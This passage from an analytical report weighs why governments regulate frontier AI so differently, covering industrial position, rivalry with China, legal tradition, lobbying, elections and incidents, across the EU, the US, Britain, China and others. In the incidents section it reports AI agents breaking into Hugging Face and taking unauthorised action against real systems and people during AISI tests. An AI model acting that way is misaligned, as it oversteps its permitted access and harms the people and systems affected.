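Britain's next steps are even harder to explain by belief. In November 2023 Peter Kyle, then Labour's spokesman on technology, said it was "not good enough" for Sunak to warn of national security risks and then refuse to hurry. Kyle wanted binding requirements. Labour won the election in July 2024 and he became the minister responsible, but no bill followed while he held the post. He said he was dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the whole British state, and called for humility and "statecraft". Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government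 may have feared losing foreign investment, especially from the United States. Nothing in their account indicates that Kyle had become less worried about AI, but he had moved from opposition into office, where a law could have downsides for him.

### Washington in 2023, 2025 and 2026

The timing of President Biden's October 2023 order fits fairly well with the idea that beliefs about superintelligence shaped it. Altman asked the Senate for licensing in May, the extinction statement followed, and the order then required reports on models larger than any that existed. But Ritchie and colleagues point out that the order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and AI's effect on workers, so alarm about superintelligence can explain only part of it.

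The United States had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, and those controls built on measures from Trump's first term. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had warned that America was unprepared to compete in AI and advised caution about regulation. The reporting duty was new in 2023, and it is the part that laboratory leaders' warnings could plausibly explain.

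In 2025, OpenAI's and Google's submissions to the White House reinforced a policy change that was already under way. Trump ended the reporting duty on his first day in office, and three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which in Abiri's reading dismissed AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership. In February Vice-President Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". In March OpenAI's submission warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google's described a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle.

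Altman had not begun to predict a later date for superintelligence in the meantime. If believing that superintelligence would arrive early normally led to strict rules, Washington should have tightened its rules that winter instead of dropping them.

A belief about rivals fits the push to deregulate better, since officials and companies both cited China as the reason for it. But Abiri argues that this reasoning persists because it is useful to companies that want less oversight and to politicians who want a simple story. If so, the stated fear of China could be a result of the wish to deregulate as well as a cause of it. Comparing two presidents also can't isolate the effect of any belief, because their parties, advisers and supporters differed too.

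The months after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April 2026 are a better comparison, because the president was the same before and after. The June order on testing cyber capabilities came after Mythos, and the September accord came after the break-in at Hugging Face. Both responses followed something a model had done. This administration had not moved towards any oversight of frontier models in response to the same laboratory leaders' forecasts, which had been public for years.

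Beliefs may still have played a part, because a demonstration can also change what officials expect next. An official who has watched a model break into operating systems may take warnings about loss of control more seriously. But officials who don't expect superintelligence could also want defences against a tool that can already find thousands of security holes. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic, and midterm elections were approaching. At most, the American episodes support the conclusion that forecasts alone had little effect on federal rules in 2025 and early 2026.

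### What studies of official texts can establish

Several scholars have looked for governments' beliefs in the texts those governments write. They mostly use the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a widely shared picture of a desirable future that science and technology could bring about. An imaginary is broader than a timeline or a risk estimate because it includes who ought to be in charge and what the technology is for.

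In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared fourteen strategy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, nearly all published between 2017 and 2020. They read the documents closely, grouped the recurring themes and studied how these formed a story. All four governments told nearly the same story, in which AI was inevitable, a country that fell behind would suffer, the future was uncertain, and the nation therefore needed leadership.

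The futures they described differed widely. Germany emphasised manufacturing and ethics, France human flourishing, the United States free enterprise and national greatness, and China social order through monitoring. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions can lock a country into the future its government has announced, because the government spends heavily on it. They also treat the always imminent arrival of general AI as a myth, meaning a story that has influence whether or not it is true.

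The study is evidence that all four countries feared falling behind well before ChatGPT. Because they shared this fear, it can't by itself explain why their rules later diverged. Their different visions seem more likely to explain it, but France and Germany also had different visions and are now under the same AI Act. Bareis and Katzenbach also say that their method does not focus mainly on the content of policy, so they did not test whether a country's vision matched its rules.

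Bakiner (2023) studied 302 papers that companies, campaigners and others sent in response to the EU's draft AI Act. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary in *The Stories We Govern By*, the respondents disagreed about what AI fundamentally is, how far law can or should steer technology, and how much lawmakers should intervene in scientific and technical disputes. Different kinds of organisation described the problems differently, and they also disagreed with the lawmakers.

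The 302 responses Bakiner studied cover a wider range of views than a few documents would. But the respondents chose to take part, and organisations wrote what they wanted lawmakers to hear. They may have described AI in ways that supported the rules they already preferred. The draft Act also had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the responses reveal little about views on the duties that frontier developers now have. To measure the submissions' influence, a researcher would have to compare them with later versions of the Act and find out why each clause changed.

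Oldenburg and Papyshev's own study covers three manifestos, each representing a different camp. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, represents people who fear extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen represents those who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by critics of the large technology companies, represents those who focus on present harms such as surveillance and bias. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined each manifesto for four things: the desired future, the expected winners and losers, AI's place in the history of technology, and how much control people are believed to have.

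Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each camp narrows the debate by treating AI's course as largely settled. The first camp asks for strict international control, the second for freedom from regulation, and the third for power to refuse harmful systems. Their analysis shows clearly how a view of the future can go with a policy. But none of the three texts comes from a government. Oldenburg and Papyshev also call their analysis a "snapshot" and claim only that such narratives could enter policy.

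Where they do mention a law, it only partly fits the camp they link it to. They associate the third camp with the AI Act, which they describe as addressing present harms rather than speculative future risks. That description fits the Act's rules on recruitment or credit scoring, but not its chapter on models with systemic risk, whose recitals mention problems of control, or the Code of Practice, which requires every upper-tier signatory to assess loss of control.

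In the most recent of these studies, also about the EU, Oleart and Flores Moleón coded the Act, the Code and a set of 2019 ethics guidelines along eight dimensions, including the desired future, the risks named and the actors trusted to govern. They argue that the EU has adopted Silicon Valley's habit of treating social problems as technical ones, and that large companies now help produce the rules that apply to them. If they are right, European officials and American executives share an important belief, which therefore can't explain why EU rules are binding and US federal rules mostly aren't. All three texts come from the EU, so the study doesn't compare the EU with a government that holds other beliefs.

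None of these four studies shows that a belief caused a rule, and larger samples alone wouldn't solve the problem. Officials often write a strategy or a recital after they have decided what to do, and they choose words that colleagues and voters will accept. The stated belief may therefore result from the policy, or both may result from something else, such as a large local industry. Stronger evidence would come from tracing a single clause through successive drafts, with a record of who asked for each change and why. The record for New York's RAISE Act comes close to this, and it points to industry pressure and the governor's complaint that the bill was too vague as reasons for the changes.

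## What else could explain the differences?

Besides beliefs about superintelligence, at least six factors could explain why governments regulate frontier AI so differently: industrial position, rivalry between states, legal tradition, lobbying, elections and incidents. These explanations overlap a good deal. For example, a company that opposes a rule may mention both local jobs and Chinese competitors in a letter to a minister, and the letter then looks like evidence for lobbying, industrial position and rivalry between states.

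### Industrial position

A government that hosts a promising AI laboratory, or hopes to, has something to lose from strict rules. If this explains the differences, we would expect such governments to regulate model developers lightly and other governments to be freer to be strict.

The negotiations over the EU's AI Act in late 2023 are the usual example. According to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), France had proposed bringing general-purpose models into the Act about eighteen months earlier. Europe then gained AI labs that looked like possible competitors to the American ones. Mistral, founded in Paris by three French researchers in spring 2023, raised €105 million that June. In early November, the German company Aleph Alpha announced about $500 million in funding from investors including Bosch and SAP.

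That month France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for general-purpose models. They wanted companies to regulate themselves so that European developers could "emerge and carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and for a few weeks the dispute threatened the whole Act.

Mistral had unusually good connections to the French government. Cédric O, whom Kraus describes as one of its co-founders, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs and was a founding member of President Macron's party. He warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if complying with it cost too much. France changed its position a year before Donald Trump was re-elected, so American pressure under Trump can't explain the change.

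The December agreement gave the three governments part of what they wanted. The heavier duties began at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which probably no European model had reached, and a code of practice was to supply the details. The duties were still binding, though. Having a laboratory to protect seems to have changed what France asked for and softened the agreement, but not to have determined the outcome. It also doesn't explain why Italy, which had no comparable laboratory, joined the paper.

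The governments may have overestimated what they were protecting. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, and later that year Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete on large language models. Ministers in 2023 did have some reason to worry that companies would leave. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the Act to slow innovation in the EU, and 16% said they were considering giving up AI development or moving abroad. However, start-ups risked nothing by saying this in a survey, and it might have helped them get a lighter law.

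Governments without a frontier laboratory are a better test, because they have no local company to shield. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty of them, counting the EU as one. (The EU qualifies despite being home to Mistral, because the estimated computation used for Mistral's models is below California's threshold.) The study recorded every relevant provision in the jurisdictions' legal texts on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

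That fits poorly with the industrial explanation, which predicts stricter rules where there is no laboratory to protect. One reply is that these governments have little leverage. Schwab and colleagues write that such governments have to govern models built by companies they cannot license or tax, and that many care more about getting a share of AI's benefits. This is reasonable, but it means that light rules can result whether or not a country hosts a laboratory. Kenya and Nigeria fit the original prediction better, since both are drafting demanding duties for providers. California doesn't fit it, since it has both leading laboratories and a frontier law.

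### Rivalry between states

American officials most often cite fear of losing to China as their reason for light rules. When Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race without it, as Abiri notes. DeepSeek's R1 model had caused record losses in Nvidia's shares that January, and one influential Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". If this fear drives policy, we would expect every government in the race to avoid rules that slow its own labs, and the one that is behind to avoid them most.

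Independent assessments in mid-2026 put China's best AI systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). Yet Chinese developers must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, a requirement American developers don't face.

The rivalry explanation can be defended in two ways. First, China may be avoiding rules that would slow its laboratories. Its assessment is mostly about content and may delay a capable model very little, and most of its documents on severe risk are only guidance. Second, a government can use regulation to compete. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argues that China's crackdown on its internet platforms pushed them towards core technologies such as AI. If she is right, rivalry can lead to regulation as well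 as deregulation, and predicting which would require knowing a government's industrial strategy.

Rivalry with China doesn't easily explain the Trump administration's chip policy. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, though none had shipped by then. A government whose main fear was a Chinese lead would probably withhold the chips. It could instead believe that selling them keeps China dependent on American technology, but if rivalry can explain both selling and withholding chips, it doesn't help much in predicting which a government will do.

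Rivalry between Washington and Beijing can give smaller countries a reason to wait. Tran argues that South Korea, Singapore and India have the technical ability and the freedom to deal with both, and that they benefit from delaying commitments until it is clearer which technologies and rules will prevail. South Korea seems to contradict this, because it passed a binding law in 2024. But the law's fines are very small and it uses the American threshold, so someone who already accepts Tran's argument could still interpret it as a hedge.

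In Britain, pressure from the United States may matter more than rivalry with China. Ritchie and colleagues discuss the argument that the Trump administration might treat British rules for American models as overreach. Kraus reports that in February 2025 Trump signed an order threatening tariffs and other measures against foreign actions that discriminate against American companies. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so developers have less reason to change their models to satisfy British law. The United States lobbied against the AI Act too, but the EU kept the Act's requirements for frontier models. Market size may therefore explain part of the difference between Britain and the EU that rivalry with China does not.

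### Legal tradition

Lawyers and legislators tend to reuse the legal approaches they know. The AI Act follows EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer assesses a product against set requirements before selling it, and technical standards spell out the details of those requirements. China already had a filing system for recommendation algorithms when it began to register generative AI services in 2023. In the United States, states can usually legislate where Congress hasn't, and California did this for car emissions and privacy long before it did so for frontier models.

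The survey by Schwab and colleagues supports this explanation more clearly than the industrial one. In their sample, four in five of the bodies responsible for governing general-purpose AI had mandates that predated the technology. Duties to report incidents mostly ran through channels from older regimes, such as those for financial firms or online platforms, and applied to whoever those regimes already covered. These tended to be the companies that use AI models, since no older regulator had been in charge of the companies that build them.

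Legal tradition explains the rules on applications well but the rules on frontier models poorly. The Commission's original proposal, which sorted AI by intended purpose and left out general-purpose models, is what one would expect from the EU's legal tradition. Chapter V, which regulates those models, departs from that tradition, as does its use of a compute threshold, which the Americans also used.

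Every large country also has more than one regulatory tradition to draw on. The United States leaves most software unregulated, but it licenses nuclear reactors, certifies aircraft and approves medicines before sale. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other advocates of licensing cite aviation for that reason. Britain's preference for letting existing regulators handle AI follows tradition, but so does its system for approving medicines. Tradition seems to determine what a rule looks like once a government has decided to have one, but it is less useful for predicting whether legislators will compare AI to software or to aircraft.

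American federalism is also only a partial explanation. It allowed California, New York and Illinois to pass frontier laws without waiting for the federal government, but the other 47 states have the same powers, so it doesn't explain why these three acted.

### Lobbying

Technology companies spend large sums to influence governments. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups, put the industry's yearly spending on lobbying the EU at €151 million in 2025, a third more than two years earlier. In the United States, Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each.

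Election funds are larger. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back the group, which favours a single national framework and opposes candidates who want strict state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both sides eventually had more money, since these figures predate most of the 2026 campaign.

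The figures show how much the companies think is at stake, but not whether the money changed a rule. Lobbying disclosures cover a company's whole agenda, which for Meta also includes competition law and children's use of social media. Companies spend heavily in Brussels partly because the EU writes binding rules, so a simple comparison across governments could make it look as though lobbying causes strict laws.

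Following one decision over time is more informative. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months before the administration allowed the H200 sales. Fear of China would have predicted blocking the sales, so this case helps separate that explanation from lobbying, when the two are usually hard to tell apart. In New York, the governor's amendments weakened the RAISE Act after months of industry pressure. In the AI Act negotiations, Mistral's campaign came before a partial concession, though Kraus notes that much wealthier companies were lobbying too.

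Illinois is the clearest case that industry lobbying fails to explain. Its legislature kept a compulsory audit that trade groups opposed but OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed, so the industry was divided. When Brockman and Anthropic fund opposing sides in an election, an observer can't even infer from AI companies' total spending which way they are pushing. Businesses also sometimes support regulation. Those that answered the European Commission's first consultation on an AI law, in 2020, favoured lighter rules than campaigners and academics did, but most still supported mandatory requirements.

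Almost no comparable information about lobbying in China is public. Companies there presumably try to influence their regulators too, and the lack of disclosures is a poor reason to think they fail.

### Elections and voters

If party politics explains AI rules, policy should change when the governing party does, as it did in the United States. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The laboratories, the constitution and the lobbyists had not changed. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, but the Republicans had made their promise six months earlier, so R1 can't have been the reason.

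Which party is in power explains less in other countries. Britain still has no frontier AI law, although Labour promised one before it took power in 2024. South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 with votes from both main parties. The Act took effect as planned in January 2026, even though the presidency had passed from the conservatives to the liberals in June 2025.

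Policy can also change without an election. California's governor vetoed one frontier AI bill and signed another a year later. Kraus points out that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed one of the country's major state AI laws in 2024 but by August 2025 supported a federal moratorium on such laws. Both governors are Democrats, and neither faced an election in between.

Voters could influence rules without changing the party in power, if politicians try to give them what they want. To test what people want, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Varying the combinations allowed the researchers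 to work out how much each feature affected people's choices. In ordinary polls, by contrast, a person can favour everything at once.

Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation, an effect about four times as large as that of either of the other features. People preferred safety in all seven countries, although in China the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, where people also preferred government authority to company self-regulation.

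Germany is under the AI Act, while Britain and the US federal government rely on voluntary testing. People in these countries therefore have similar preferences but very different rules, and Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach is the least consistent with what people, including Americans, want. But the experiment asked about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so it didn't directly measure views on regulating frontier AI. Someone could want the police to use AI cautiously and have no opinion about how OpenAI tests a model.

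Preferences also matter more to politicians when people vote on them. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres, taken together, had strongly influenced their vote. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships and took full control of six more state governments. If party control explains frontier laws, some of those states should pass them in 2027 or 2028, and the explanation will look considerably weaker if none does.

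### Incidents

Governments often regulate after something goes wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents involving their own models, according to Mondaq. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also published an account of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during its own tests, and recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs, as Schwab and colleagues report.

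These incidents are the nearest thing to an experiment in frontier AI policy, because every government learned of roughly the same events within a few weeks. If incidents determine rules, the governments should have changed their rules in the same direction and by similar amounts.

| Government | Main response by December 2026 | What it already had |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Requests for information in August and November; a public warning that it could recall models | Investigative powers under the AI Act, in force since 2 August |
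| United States | A voluntary accord with six executives in September; a task force in October | Testing agreements and executive orders |
| United Kingdom | An amendment on AI incidents to a cybersecurity bill; a call for international "guardrails" | AISI, and a bill already before Parliament |
| China | An agreement with the United States on a channel for AI incidents | Talks on trade and AI with Washington |

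All four governments acted after the breach, which supports it as an explanation. But each mostly used tools it already had, so the breach seems to explain the timing of their actions much better than it explains which actions they took.

Even the timing is doubtful evidence in the EU's case. The European Commission's enforcement powers began three weeks after the breach, on a date legislators had set in 2024. Its August requests also covered training data, which had nothing to do with rogue agents. The Commission would probably have sent some questions that month anyway. The recall warning and the November questions are better evidence because they concerned the incidents directly.

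The comparison is also weakened because the incidents didn't affect the four governments equally. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American, so Trump could invite executives to the White House and get their signatures. The Commission could not be sure that the AI Act covered tests inside a laboratory. Britain had an institute that had experienced the problem itself. The Chinese government had no direct authority over any of the three companies, and a channel to Washington may have been the most useful thing it could get.

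Legislatures reacted too, though none of these four governments had a new frontier law by December. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, but the government didn't introduce one. US House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. It plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to quickly assess the causes of AI malfunctions, and to advise Congress on how to respond.

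The strictest rules came before the breach. The AI Act, South Korea's law and California's law were already in force, and the governor of Illinois had signed his state's law on 6 July, a few days before the breach. Incidents can't explain any of these laws, unless earlier, smaller ones count. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 did affect the AI Act, but it was a new capability rather than an accident.

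*Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this distinction may not matter much. Its author combined a database of worldwide news articles with Google search data and a hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. New capabilities drove media coverage, and coverage tended to go with more regulation. The author adds that even coverage that isn't alarming might lead to more regulation. But journalists also write about regulation, so some of the correlation could come from regulation causing coverage.

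### What studies of many governments have found

Nobody appears to have measured all six explanations across many countries with frontier rules as the outcome. The nearest studies measure something related.

The most developed study, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), compares American states by applying qualitative comparative analysis to 385 state AI bills. This method looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome, and it allows several combinations to produce the same result, whereas an ordinary statistical model estimates the separate effect of each factor. The conditions were the age of the population, income, poverty, the governor's party and how the state usually votes.

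States tended to have many AI bills if they had either a younger population that leans Democratic or high income and a Democratic governor. They tended to have few if they had a Republican electorate, an older and poorer population, or an older population and a Republican governor. Denford and colleagues conclude that a state needs both the capacity and the political will to regulate.

California, New York and Illinois have both of the combinations that favour legislation, and all three have frontier AI laws. But Maryland, New Jersey and Washington State also have both combinations, and none of them has such a law. The study counts bills introduced on everything from deepfakes to hiring, and introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. The count is also uncertain, since the trade group CCIA found about three times as many state AI bills in 2025 alone, presumably because it used a much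 broader definition.

Wealth may have the opposite effect elsewhere. *Lawful but Awful (2025)*, a worldwide survey of laws on false information online, found that poorer and less free countries tended to introduce them first. Such laws can protect the public or silence a government's critics, and silencing critics would appeal most to governments where civil liberties are weak. This pattern fits China's early rules on AI-generated content better than the American study's findings do. It has little bearing on rules about catastrophic risk, which have mostly appeared in rich democracies.

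Comparisons of national strategies find more agreement than difference. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies (2026)* examined 74 strategies and found that 71 support national AI research and 68 support ethical use. Goals that nearly every country shares can't explain why their laws differ, so researchers should probably compare duties and penalties instead.

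Prabhakar and colleagues do look at duties, and record separately whether a provision is legally binding and how clear it is. Their comparison covers seven countries and the EU up to 15 August 2026. They chose the eight for their variety and warn that they are not a representative sample of governments. They assess policies as written, and don't estimate their effects or ask what caused them. A project at Cambridge University's Bennett School deals more directly with causes. Its researchers are studying how AI policies spread between countries and why some governments make firmer commitments than others.

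### Why the explanations are hard to separate

There are seven explanations, including beliefs, and seven governments if the three American states count as one case: the EU, the US federal government, the states, China, the UK, South Korea and Japan. An analyst could score every government on every explanation, give each explanation a weight and add up the results to predict how strict the rules are. The analyst could almost always find seven weights that reproduce all seven outcomes exactly, even if the outcomes were random numbers, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that the explanations are right.

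Adding more governments to the comparison would help only if they decided independently, and they often don't. New York and Illinois copied much of their text from California, and the EU and the United States consulted some of the same experts. The possible explanations also occur together. The United States has the leading laboratories, the strongest rivalry with China and very large election funds, so comparing it with Japan can't show which of these matters.

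The table gives a rough judgement of whether each government's rules for frontier developers match what each explanation would predict. "Unclear" means the public evidence is too thin to say.

| Explanation | EU | US federal | Three US states | China | UK | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial position | Partly | Fits | Doesn't fit | Partly | Fits | Partly | Partly |
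| Rivalry between states | Doesn't fit | Fits, except for chip sales | Doesn't fit | Partly | Partly, through American pressure | Partly | Unclear |
| Legal tradition | Partly | Partly | Partly | Fits | Fits | Unclear | Fits |
| Lobbying | Partly | Fits | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Elections | Unclear | Fits | Partly | Not applicable | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Unclear |
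| Incidents | Partly | Partly | Doesn't fit | Unclear | Partly | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
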